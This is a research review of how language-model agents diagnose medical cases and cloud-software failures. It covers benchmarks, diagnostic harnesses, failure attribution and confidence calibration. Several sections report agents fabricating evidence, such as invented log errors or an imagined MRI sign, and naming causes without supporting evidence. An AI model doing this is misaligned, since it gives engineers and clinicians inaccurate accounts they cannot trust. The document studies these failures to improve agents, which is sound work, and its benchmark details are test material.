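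Eight models worked through 50 cases each. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Between the first and last turns, the answer changed from wrong to right in only seven episodes and from right to wrong in two. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 40% correct after the first turn to 44% after the last, and GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 24% to 30%. The other six models had the same accuracy after the last turn as after the first.

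Most of the answers the models kept were wrong. The published scores imply that models began with the wrong group in 326 episodes, and that later evidence led them to the right one in about 2% of those.

The researchers interpret this as anchoring on the first evidence. The models may also lack the necessary knowledge, since a model that has never learned how a group operates won't recognise it however many clues it sees. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and was never right, so willingness to revise is not enough. Seeing its own earlier answers may also have encouraged a model to repeat them. Giving the models all the evidence in one message would help to separate these explanations. If they then did much better, the cause would be receiving the evidence in instalments.

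The test also records only which group the model ranks first. If a model's confidence in that group fell from 90% to 55%, it would still count as unchanged, even though that might be a reasonable revision. The researchers ran each episode only once, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or at its minimum.

### Questions that lose their relevance

In five of *AbductionBench*'s other datasets, four medical and one on cloud failures, the model chooses what to ask or which tool to call. Another language model judges whether each action is relevant to the correct answer. The share of relevant actions fell for every model as episodes went on, from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 46% to 24% for Gemma 4 31B, and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The Qwen 3.5 models began at 30% or less and ended below 10%. A correct final answer tended to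 be more likely when the first question was relevant.

The researchers warn that the later steps come only from longer episodes, which tend to be harder or less successful. This alone can produce a decline. Suppose half the cases are easy and end after five questions, 60% of which are relevant, while the other half are hard and last for fifteen questions, 20% of which are relevant. The average would drop from 40% to 20% after the fifth question, although the model never got worse within any case.

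Relevance to the correct answer also differs from information gain. If the checkout's real fault is a leak, measuring the provider's delay is the most informative test in the table above, because a normal reading rules out the leading rival explanation. A judge who knows the answer is a leak might still call that test irrelevant, so the low percentages may understate how useful the questions were.

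### Knowing the diagnosis and knowing when to give it

An agent also has to decide when to stop. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on 1,050 published medical cases. The model gets ten candidate diagnoses, then one finding at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, it either waits or gives a diagnosis, which ends the case.

Each case has a boundary, the first point at which the findings rule out every candidate except the right one. On average it comes after 21 findings. Three models from different companies placed the boundary independently, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed exactly. Five graduate students with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 cases and rated 94% of the annotations accurate by majority vote.

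The researchers measure the model's belief from the probabilities it gives to the possible diagnoses, not from a self-rating. At each step, a program copies the conversation and adds the beginning of an answer, stopping just before the letter of a diagnosis. It then reads the probability the model gives each of the ten letters and divides each probability by their total. If C has a probability of 0.24 and all ten letters together have 0.60, the model's belief in C is 0.40. The added text never enters the real conversation, so the measurement doesn't change what the model does next.

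By this measure, models often identified the correct diagnosis once the evidence was sufficient. In cases still open at the boundary, their average belief in the correct diagnosis was between 0.70 and 0.86. They were much worse at timing their answers. The last column gives the share of early answers in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Too early | At the boundary | Late | Never | Too early, thinking mode |
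|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 36.6% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% | 37.4% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0% | 44.3% | 7.9% | 30.9% | Not tested |

Stronger models answered too early less often, but some failed to answer at all. A margin of two findings on either side of the boundary improved the figures but did not change this pattern.

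When they reasoned first, all seven models tested both with and without thinking answered early in at least 94% of cases, and six became less accurate. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Perhaps writing out the reasoning leads a model to argue for one diagnosis and then act on it, much as a supporting argument raised plausibility ratings in the earlier experiments. Feng and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and most of the models are small or middle-sized, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems.

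### What moves a model that shouldn't

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the findings makes no difference once they have all arrived. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the boundary, 29% to 53% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. Much of this happened because a model that stopped early had seen different findings in each order. But even when a model reached the boundary in both orders with nearly identical beliefs, up to 21% of outcomes differed.

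Some of this is general instability. Changing only the letters assigned to the candidate diagnoses changed 10% to 29% of outcomes.

They also tested the effect of adding text with no useful information. At the same point in a case, they added a repeat of an earlier finding to one copy of the conversation and a remark such as "The weather is sunny today" to another. The model's next response differed between the two copies in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. An agent that reads logs will constantly encounter both repeated and irrelevant text.

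The researchers added an invented finding to each of 318 cases. Each finding pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis and had a weak and a strong version. In one case, doctors had injected dye into a woman's womb, and X-rays showed it entering the bowel, which identified an abnormal passage between a fallopian tube and the bowel. The invented finding was an inflamed cervix. This supports chronic cervicitis, one of the other candidate diagnoses, and the patient may well have it, but cervicitis can't explain the dye in her bowel.

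When the researchers inserted the finding early, the strong version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak version did. Part of this difference is reasonable, since stronger evidence should raise belief more. But after all the original evidence had arrived, including the decisive finding, belief in the wrong diagnosis was still 4 to 13 points higher with the strong version, and final accuracy was 1 to 27 points lower. Even when the inserted finding came after the boundary, the correct diagnosis ended with the highest probability less often with the strong version, by 4 to 18 points.

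Even a decisive finding is rarely perfectly conclusive, so a small lasting effect could be reasonable. A loss of up to 27 points is much harder to justify. In an outage investigation, the equivalent would be a prominent but unrelated error message that still influences the agent after another test has identified the cause.

### Making a model wait

To measure how much early answers reduce accuracy, Feng and colleagues blocked every diagnosis before the boundary and then let the model continue normally. Accuracy rose by 30 to 48 percentage points in the cases that a model had originally answered too early. This shows that many of the errors were avoidable, but nobody knows the boundary in advance during a real diagnosis.

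The paper's practical remedy, EVD-Harness, separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. When the model proposes one, a second call reviews it against the other candidates and lists the evidence still missing. The reviewer must support its verdict with passages copied exactly from the patient's record, and a program checks that they appear there. If the reviewer finds a gap or the quotations don't match, the system waits for the next finding. The model also receives reference notes, drawn from other case reports, on which findings distinguish similar diseases.

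Accuracy rose for all five models, from 60.9% to 75.6% for Qwen3.8 27B and from 34.2% to 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's gain was so large mainly because it had previously given no answer in 60% of cases, which counted as errors. The reference notes, which told the models what to look for, contributed more than the reviewer. When the researchers removed one component at a time on 200 cases, accuracy fell by 9 to 14.5 points without the notes and by 3.5 to 9 points without the reviewer.

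The baselines are somewhat unstable. Kimi K2.6 answered too early in 17% of cases in the timing experiment but in 50% when it served as the baseline for EVD-Harness, so the size of the improvement may depend on the set-up. The evidence also arrived on a fixed schedule, and the right diagnosis was always on the list. An agent that must find its own evidence could wait indefinitely for a finding it never requests.

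### Graph of States: a record outside the conversation

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of States*, designed a system for agents that do find their own evidence. They examined the traces of ordinary agents on medical cases and computer failures, and named four ways in which investigations go wrong:

- **Evidence fabrication:** the agent invents an observation, such as a "connection refused" error in a log that is normal.
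- **Context drift:** it loses track of the investigation, and repeats a query or revives a hypothesis that it has already ruled out.
- **Failed backtracking:** it protects a refuted hypothesis. When an X-ray shows no ankle fracture, it proposes a fracture too small for X-rays to detect.
- **Early stopping:** it reports a memory fault without looking for the leak that caused it.

Luo and colleagues attribute the first two to keeping hypotheses and facts together in one long conversation, and the last two to letting the model decide freely when to turn back or go deeper. Graph of States addresses the first problem with a causal graph. Its nodes are symptoms, evidence and hypotheses, and each hypothesis has a confidence score. Links show which symptom suggested a hypothesis, which evidence supports or refutes it, and which broader hypothesis it refines. For example, "full disk on the database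 server" might be a second-level hypothesis that refines the first-level hypothesis "database fault".

The system investigates the hypothesis with the highest confidence on the current level. A central agent plans the work, and specialist agents, such as a radiologist or a network operator, use tools to collect evidence. The central agent then adds their findings to the graph and raises or lowers the confidence scores. Fixed rules decide what happens next:

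1. **Backtracking.** If a broader hypothesis behind the current one no longer has the highest confidence on its level, the system returns to that level and deletes every hypothesis below it.
2. **Drilling down.** If the leading hypothesis is ahead of the second by more than a set amount, δ, and has at least η pieces of supporting evidence, the central agent judges whether it is specific enough. If so, the system reports it. If not, the agent splits it into narrower hypotheses.
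3. **Staying put.** Otherwise, the system collects more evidence on the same level.

In the checkout case, suppose δ is 0.2 and η is 2. The slow-provider hypothesis starts 0.25 ahead of the leak, and the timeouts and exhausted connections support it, so the system splits it into narrower hypotheses, such as a slow fraud check and a network fault. The provider's delay then turns out to be normal. The slow-provider hypothesis falls to 0.10, behind the leak at 0.46, so the system deletes both narrower hypotheses and turns to the leak. An agent without such a rule might have kept looking for a slow fraud check.

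A hypothesis can satisfy the rule for drilling down and still be more likely false than true. The leak, for example, now leads "something else" by 0.23, which satisfies δ, and the system would report it at 0.46 if the central agent considered "code leak" specific enough. As in the Ruby package, more timeouts could still count as supporting evidence.

### Results and ablations

Luo and colleagues tested the system on 138 medical cases and 150 real failures at the computer maker Lenovo. The agents saw only the initial symptoms or alert and had to request everything else. All the methods used GPT-5.1 (November 2025). Each of the eight baselines used either a single agent or a team, with one of four ways of organising the reasoning, from a simple chain of thought to a "forest" of branching lines. The table includes the strongest baseline on each measure. One clinical researcher marked the medical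 answers, and a language model marked the Lenovo ones.

| Method | Medical: exact | Medical: exact or related | Lenovo: exact | Lenovo: exact or related | Cost per case, medical / Lenovo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of States | 39.9% | 79.0% | 70.7% | 88.0% | $0.12 / $0.10 |
| Single agent, chain | 24.6% | 48.6% | 26.7% | 81.3% | $0.03 / $0.03 |
| Team, chain | 23.2% | 50.7% | 34.0% | 82.7% | $0.07 / $0.05 |
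| Team, forest | 26.1% | 65.9% | 28.0% | 86.7% | $0.73 / $0.94 |

Nearly every method found the right general area of the Lenovo failures, but Graph of States found the exact cause twice as often as the best baseline. In one incident, it traced a file system that had become read-only to corrupted file-system records.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the single agents could make only five requests for evidence, while each specialist in Graph of States could make three. Each specialist in the teams could also make three, but on the Lenovo failures the teams divided the work differently, with separate agents for the processor, memory and disk that could see only the data for their own component. These differences may explain part of the gap. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the incident records are confidential.

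The researchers used only the medical cases to test the system with parts removed. A language model graded these answers, and it was a stricter grader than the clinical researcher.

| Version | Exact | Exact or related |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Without the focus on the leading hypothesis | 19.6% | 67.4% |
| Structured text instead of the causal graph | 18.1% | 59.4% |
| Without the causal graph | 12.3% | 48.6% |
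| Without the rules for moving between levels | 12.3% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary single agent, chain of thought | 21.0% | 47.8% |

Every reduced version found fewer exact diagnoses than the ordinary single agent. The parts evidently depend on one another, so these drops don't measure how much the graph or the rules would add to a simpler agent. The marking is also noisy, since the language model marked four of ten medical answers inconsistently when the researchers had it mark each one five times.

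They also counted the four failures by hand. Fabricated evidence fell from 22% in the baselines to zero in Graph of States, which accepts evidence only from actual tool results. Early stopping fell from 64% to 19%, and failed backtracking from 53% to 31%. Luo and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the failed cases, but they fit a total of 288, the number of cases in the two datasets combined. Graph of States failed on fewer than half of those. Because it is unclear which total they used, the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

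In one medical case, the rules helped Graph of States revise its hypothesis but not choose useful tests. A single agent suspected a spinal infection and, when the MRI report didn't support it, invented a sign of infection on the scan. Graph of States accepted the report and moved on to an autoimmune disease, but then chose unhelpful tests until its budget ran out. Choosing an irrelevant test was its most common error, at 56%. The system decides which hypothesis to investigate but doesn't calculate which test would distinguish it from its rivals, so a calculation like de Kleer and Williams's might help.

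An external record can also show what depends on a discarded premise. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to convert each statement in a conversation into entries in a map of what each claim depends on. When someone withdraws a claim, a simple program follows the links and flags everything that depends on it. In the checkout case, all three named hypotheses assume that the shop serves its other pages from stored copies. If that proved false, the program would flag all three for review. The method improved answers to questions about facts that had changed, but the researchers didn't test it on finding causes.

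Graph of States relies on confidence scores that Luo and colleagues don't test separately. The central agent, itself a language model, sets each score after reading the findings, and no formula ties the change to how probable the findings were. When the researchers varied δ and η, moderate values gave more exact diagnoses than low ones, while very high values led to vaguer answers. So the scores affect what the system does, but nobody has checked whether they are calibrated. Backtracking only needs the scores to be in the right order, but drilling down also depends on the gaps between them, so an overconfident central agent could satisfy δ before the evidence justified it.

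## How often do such agents find the real root cause?

Published accuracy ranges from under 10% to 86% on failures in cloud software, where many small services run on shared machines. The studies differ in the models they test, and also in the faults, the evidence and the rules for marking an answer correct.

### Three hypotheses for every failure

Riddell and colleagues report the lowest figures. They tested six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, on 300 faults deliberately introduced into two demonstration systems. MicroSS had 152 of the faults and Online Boutique, an imitation shop, had 148. The agents had to return three ranked hypotheses in each of 48,000 runs, which varied the model, prompt and evidence.

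Every run began with the alerts that the fault had triggered. The researchers compared three ways of working:

- **Single pass:** the model also received a full map of the system and answered at once.
- **ReAct:** the agent alternated between reasoning and looking up parts of the map with tools.
- **Plan-and-execute:** the agent wrote a plan first, then carried it out and revised it along the way.

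A hypothesis counted as correct only if it named both the right component and the right type of fault. Qwen 3 32B did best overall:

| Workflow (Qwen 3 32B) | MicroSS, first hypothesis | MicroSS, top three | Online Boutique, first hypothesis | Online Boutique, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 31% | 36% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| ReAct | 29% | 35% | 3.5% | 8.8% |
| Plan-and-execute | 24% | 30% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
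| Random guessing | 2% | 6% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Online Boutique was much harder than MicroSS, as the random baselines show. MicroSS had ten possible locations and five types of fault, so three different random guesses would include the right one of the 50 combinations 6% of the time. Online Boutique had 15 types of fault and many more locations. Qwen's 8.8% there is about 22 times better than chance, but the true cause was still missing from about nine in ten of its lists.

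Many agents scored below the random baseline at identifying the type of fault alone. On MicroSS, three random guesses at different types would include the right one 60% of the time, but Qwen's single-pass answers included it only 51% of the time. This is probably because a model can use all three hypotheses on the same type of fault in different components. Qwen's first hypothesis had the right type 42% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

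The table also shows how often a model listed the true cause and how often it ranked that cause first. When Qwen's single-pass list for MicroSS included the true cause, that cause came first about 86% of the time (31 / 36), so perfect ranking would have raised its accuracy only from 31% to 36%. On Online Boutique, the harder system, the true cause came first in about 26% of the single-pass lists that included it and 40% of the ReAct lists that did. A random order would give 33%, so the model struggled with both listing and ranking.

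Running the models as agents helped little. On MicroSS, the smallest model, Llama 3.2, had the right location among its three hypotheses in 31% of single-pass runs, 23% of ReAct runs and 5% of plan-and-execute runs. Many plan-and-execute runs by small models broke down, for example by reaching the step limit. ReAct took 40% longer than a single pass on average, and plan-and-execute took 354% longer.

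The agents were better at describing how a fault could have spread when they used plan-and-execute instead of a single pass. With Llama 3.3 on MicroSS, at least one of the three proposed paths existed in the system in 78% of plan-and-execute runs, compared with 61% of single-pass runs. But this measure checks only whether the connections exist, not whether the fault travelled along them.

This experiment gave the agents little opportunity to do better than the single-pass model, because their tools only looked up the map and the alerts, which that model already had. The agents couldn't open another log or run a new test, so the results don't show how much an agent gains from gathering new evidence.

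Withholding measurements such as memory use typically reduced accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points, but withholding the alerts about calls between services often improved the hypotheses. Those alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models tended to focus on them and overlook other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

### Which reasoning failures go with wrong answers?

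Riddell and colleagues also had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the traces. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 to check its judgements.

| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Handling the investigation | Failing to update a belief; treating imagined tool results as real; excessive speculation; repeating steps without progress; arithmetic errors |
| Diagnosing software | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reported a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
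| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on weak evidence; anchoring; using an invalid inference; contradicting itself |

The average trace had about five of these failures. Four were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, failing to update, repeating steps and choosing evidence arbitrarily. When one of these four was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, since a difficult fault could make a model both repeat steps and get the answer wrong.

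Surprisingly, runs that relied on weak evidence were correct more often, as were runs that blamed the component that reported a symptom. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the weak hypotheses that models added to reach exactly three. They counted a run as correct if any hypothesis was right, and as flawed if any hypothesis had the failure. If a model correctly blamed a full disk and added a network fault that it could barely support, the run would count as both, although the weak evidence had nothing to do with the correct answer.

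### Right answers without the evidence

Agents in a newer study had to find their own evidence, and they did much better. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced 754 faults of 57 types into Online Boutique and TrainTicket, a larger system with 41 services. They confirmed that each fault had produced the expected symptoms, then recorded what 12 diagnostic tools returned. The benchmark replays these results, so every agent investigates the same failure but chooses which tools to use.

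An agent starts with a user's description of the failure and the lists of allowed components and fault types. After up to 20 steps, it names one component and one fault type, and both must be right.

The researchers also worked out which facts would connect the reported symptom to the cause, and which tool results would establish each fact. They allowed for more than one chain of facts, and an agent's evidence is complete if the tool results it has seen establish every fact in at least one chain.

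| Model | Online Boutique: correct | Online Boutique: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| Average of all 11 | 59% | 51% | 49% | 35% |

GPT-5 named the right cause without complete evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases. These cases make up nearly half of its correct answers.

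In one investigation, an agent blamed a deliberate delay in the product catalogue's code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the source code, which contained a three-second pause. A delay in the code was one of the allowed answers, so the agent could pick it without finding the line an engineer would need to fix.

Most of the missing checks seem to have been real gaps. The researchers reviewed 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73%, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source, and in 22% the evidence still fitted more than one cause. Only 5% had established the cause by a valid route the researchers hadn't anticipated.

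Diagnoses based on incomplete evidence were also less reliable. The published figures imply that GPT-5 was right in about 90% of its Online Boutique investigations with complete evidence and 54% of those without it. On TrainTicket, the figures were about 96% and 49%. Harder faults probably account for some of this difference. During a live incident, nobody knows in advance which evidence is needed, but an engineer can still check whether the agent has examined the component it blames.

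The agents also did much worse on hard faults than the averages suggest. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 found 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard faults were performance problems, such as a slow network, in which every service can look healthy and no error message names the cause. The best model on these faults, Qwen3.5-Plus, found 29%.

Some agents created misleading evidence. For example, an agent that tests a connection on the wrong port sees the connection fail, and may then treat the failure as a symptom of the incident.

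The software around the model affected how often the evidence was complete more than it affected accuracy. Five agent designs, each using GLM-5.1 and up to 50 tool calls, ranged from 55% to 67% accuracy on TrainTicket, while the share of investigations with complete evidence ranged from 36% to 81%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did best on both measures, but processed about 60% more text than ReAct, which had 55% accuracy and complete evidence in 38% of investigations. On Online Boutique, Codex reached 86% accuracy, the best overall result in the study.

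Showing agents three successful investigations of similar past incidents raised average accuracy across three models from 70% to 79% on Online Boutique, but lowered it from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. The drop may be because similar symptoms in TrainTicket often had different causes.

### Why the scores differ so much

Both studies used Online Boutique, but the best result on it was 8.8% with three hypotheses in the earlier study and 86% with one in *Cloud-OpsBench*. Better models explain only part of this gap, since Qwen3-14B, from the same family as the earlier study's best model, still scored 42% on Online Boutique in *Cloud-OpsBench*.

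The faults are probably a large part of the explanation. Riddell and colleagues' faults on Online Boutique were mostly overloaded machines, full disks and network problems. Wang and colleagues included many configuration mistakes, which often leave an explicit error message. Qwen3-14B scored only 8% on their hard Online Boutique faults, which were performance problems and code defects. GLM-5.1 scored 58% on the same faults, so the choice of model also matters a great deal.

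*AbductionBench* reports a much lower figure from November 2026. The best of eight models scored 10%, or five of the 50 cloud failures in the sample. With a sample this small, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, but chance alone can't explain why it scored so far below the best results in *Cloud-OpsBench*.

Several differences might explain the gap in scores between *AbductionBench* and *Cloud-OpsBench*. Most of the eight models tested on *AbductionBench* were small, and the strongest were lightweight versions such as GPT-5.6 Luna. In at least one of the benchmark's other tests, the researchers turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to its minimum. *AbductionBench* also generally compares a written answer with a single reference answer, while agents in *Cloud-OpsBench* choose from lists. None of these three studies tested the strongest models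 available at the end of 2026, which may well do better than 86%.

### When a wrong cause scores well

Answers are harder to grade when a model writes the cause in its own words. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, then asked eight models without tools to infer the cause from the title and a short summary.

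The researchers scored the answers with four automatic measures of text similarity. One of them, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. As an example of the problem, suppose the reference is "checkout requests timed out due to a code leak".

| Answer | Correct? | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Checkout requests timed out due to a traffic surge" | No | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
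| "The program never closes its database connections" | Yes | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The wrong answer scores far higher because it repeats the symptom. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in real reports, which often describe a cause as "A due to B", where A is the symptom. The summary usually mentions A, so a model can copy A and still get B wrong.

In one incident, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model attributed the problem to the file-upload function, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". Tran and colleagues report that this answer still scored highly.

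They also checked 375 answers from three models by hand. Only 99 (26.4%) were right, and 7 of those matched the reference precisely. The same models averaged between 79 and 82 out of 100 on each company's reports on BERTScore, a measure meant to capture similar meaning in different words. Reading these scores as success rates would overestimate the models about threefold.

These models, which include GPT-4.1, are old, but a newer model would face the same lack of evidence. Nothing in a report about failed attachments points to a load balancer. Often the best reply would have been to say the summary didn't contain enough information, but the models declined to give a cause in only 16 of the 375 answers.

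### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and updates it after each finding. Another chooses tests that would distinguish between those diagnoses, and a third looks for evidence against the leading one.

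The researchers tested the orchestrator on 304 difficult published cases. It started with a short description of the patient and had to request and pay for all other information. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case, while o3 alone diagnosed about 79% at about $7,850. Choosing tests to separate the leading diagnoses therefore seems to have made the investigation cheaper without making it much more accurate.

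Practising doctors averaged 20% on a subset of the cases, but they weren't allowed the colleagues, search engines and reference works they could normally consult. The cases were also unusual, so the result doesn't show how doctors and models compare on ordinary patients.

### Diagnosing an agent's own failure

Failure attribution means diagnosing why an agent failed at a task. Researchers usually ask a model to name the step that made the run fail. The trace records what the agent did, so the evidence is more complete than in most outages. Finding that step is still hard because a failed run can contain many mistakes, including some that the agent later corrected.

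Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, collected 170 failed runs and marked the first error from which each agent never recovered. In 44 runs of a system for web and file tasks, they found 295 errors in total, or nearly seven per run. Their method looks for the critical one in three stages:

1. A language model writes constraints that the run should satisfy, based on the descriptions of the tools, any rules the agent had to follow and the steps so far.
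2. The system checks each step against the constraints, using code where possible and a language model otherwise. It logs every violation with the evidence for it.
3. A language model reads the run and the log, then names the critical step and one of nine types of failure.

In one run, an agent for an online shop told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. A constraint that counted the options in the tool's response showed that this number was wrong.

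The fairest comparison is with GPT-5 reading the same run without this help. The table shows how often each named exactly the right step.

| Failed runs | Median length | GPT-5 alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

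The 80% for cloud incidents is less impressive than it looks, because a random guess among three steps would be right a third of the time. The AgentRx column also gives the result for the best of several versions on each kind of run. On cloud incidents, that version used only a checklist of questions about failure types, without the log of violations. The 75% average improvement that Barke and colleagues report is over an earlier method, not over GPT-5 alone.

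A symptom can also be easier to see in the log than its root cause. In one run, the agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF, and planned the rest of its work around that belief. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the agent. AgentRx blamed the filter because that violation was real and easy to see.

### A prompt with an explicit abductive step

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) puts abduction directly into the prompt. For each suspected error, the model uses a single reply to infer a hidden reason for the agent's action, such as a false assumption, and state the smallest correction that would have avoided the error. In the same reply, it simulates the next three to five turns and predicts whether the task would have succeeded. The answer is the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

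The researchers tested the prompt with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, on 184 failed runs. An algorithm had assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, and people had designed the system used in the other 58. The table shows how often the model named the right step.

| Prompt | Automatically assembled | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to find the error | 16.7% | 12.1% |
| Best earlier method | 28.6% | 19.0% |
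| Full three-step prompt | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Without abduction | 41.1% | 20.7% |
| Without prediction | 40.3% | 17.2% |
| Without step numbers | 17.8% | Not reported |

Abduction contributed 6 to 9 percentage points, or about eight runs in the first group and five in the second. Adding a number to the start of every turn was much simpler and mattered far more. Without these numbers, the full prompt did barely better than the plain request. The researchers don't report results for a plain request with numbered turns, so it is unclear how much of the full prompt's improvement over the plain request comes from reasoning about causes and how much from making it easier to say where the error was. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that the diagnosis depends on how a trace is presented as well as on the model that reads it.

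Finding the root cause is still difficult for newer models. In October 2026, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* described directly prompted models as performing poorly, and it examines whether they contain the relevant information but do not output it.

### Is there only one right step?

The prediction in West and colleagues' prompt is a guess, because nobody makes the correction and runs the agent again. *DoVer*, a debugging system for teams of agents, runs such tests. Its developers found that several changes could each repair the same failed run. Suppose an agent searches for the wrong product and a second agent fails to check the result. Either correcting the search or adding the check would save the run. A benchmark that accepts only one of these steps would mark the other as wrong, even though a developer could use either.

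A model may also find the marked step without working out what caused the failure. In examples from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier found the marked error by scoring each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it could not have compared possible causes.

A newer collection, Who&When Pro, has stronger evidence for its marked steps. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's developers started with successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Each inserted error was therefore enough to turn success into failure, although a correction at a later step might still have rescued the run.

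## How can a raw rating be made fit to act on?

An engineer can use an agent's ratings to decide what to check first, whether to act on a cause, and whether to record the cause as unknown. A rating can be good enough for one of these decisions but useless for the others.

If every check takes equally long, the engineer can use the order of the ratings alone to choose what to check first. If not, the engineer should divide each cause's probability by the time its check takes and start with the highest result. In the checkout case, the probabilities before any test were 0.51 for a slow provider and 0.25 for a code leak. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to confirm or rule out a slow provider, and 5 minutes for a leak. The leak is less probable but should be checked first, because its result is 0.05 per minute against 0.026 for the provider. Checking the leak first takes 5 + 0.75 × 20 = 20 minutes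 on average, and the other order takes 20 + 0.49 × 5, or about 22.5. This method requires the ratios between the ratings to be right, but it still works if the ratings are all too high by the same factor.

Acting on a cause requires ratings of the right size, since an action can be worth its cost at 0.9 but not at 0.5.

To decide when to say "cause unknown", the engineer has to compare ratings across incidents, not across the causes within one incident. The ratings should be lower when the agent's list is wrong, but they can't be if the format makes the ratings of three named causes add up to 1. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons for doubt in medical diagnosis. If the symptoms fit several diagnoses, the doctor should order another test. If the case is unlike anything the model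 can handle, the doctor should take over.

### Rating the evidence as well as the cause

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, developed a way to turn GPT-4's ratings of root causes into probabilities, using incidents from an unnamed company's cloud services. It has four steps:

1. **Find similar incidents.** A program finds the past incidents whose descriptions most resemble the new one, about 15 on average, along with their known causes.
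2. **Rate the evidence.** GPT-4 reads these and the new incident, but not the proposed cause. It writes several analyses of whether the past incidents tell it enough to judge the cause, then answers yes or no many times. The score is the share of yes answers.
3. **Rate the cause.** GPT-4 now sees the proposed cause. It analyses whether the cause is true, how well the past incidents support it and whether it is detailed enough to be useful, then gives it a score. The program averages the scores from several attempts.
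4. **Fit the scores to known results.** The program combines the two scores and sorts the proposed causes into bands of confidence. It sets the boundaries using 2,000 incidents with known causes, so that the share of correct causes in each band matches the band's label as closely as possible.

Five set-ups of GPT-4 and older models proposed the causes and were right in 22% to 43% of incidents. On 3,000 new incidents, the calibration error (ECE) was between 0.053 and 0.084. The next table averages this error over the five set-ups and shows how it changed without the evidence rating or the fitted boundaries.

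| Scores used | Fitted boundaries | Evenly spaced boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and cause | 0.074 | 0.132 |
| Cause only | 0.183 | 0.359 |

The evidence rating reduced the error more than the fitting did. When the past incidents offered little guidance, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones, and the cause rating did not show this. Writing an analysis first also helped. Without it, GPT-4 gave most incidents a low evidence score, regardless of how useful the past incidents were. But in the earlier experiment on plausibility, written arguments made ratings worse, perhaps because they gave the rater no new facts.

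GPT-4 also judged whether each proposed cause matched the real one, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the rating and the marking. People checked only the GPT-4 causes rated in the top band, and judged 86% of them clearly similar to the real cause. GPT-4 was right in only 43% of all incidents, so its highly rated causes were more likely to be right.

Anyone who repeats this with a newer model will need reliable labels for the past incidents. Automatic text similarity can't supply them, because Tran and colleagues found that it gives high scores to wrong causes that repeat the symptom. A program fitted to such labels would also rate those wrong causes highly.

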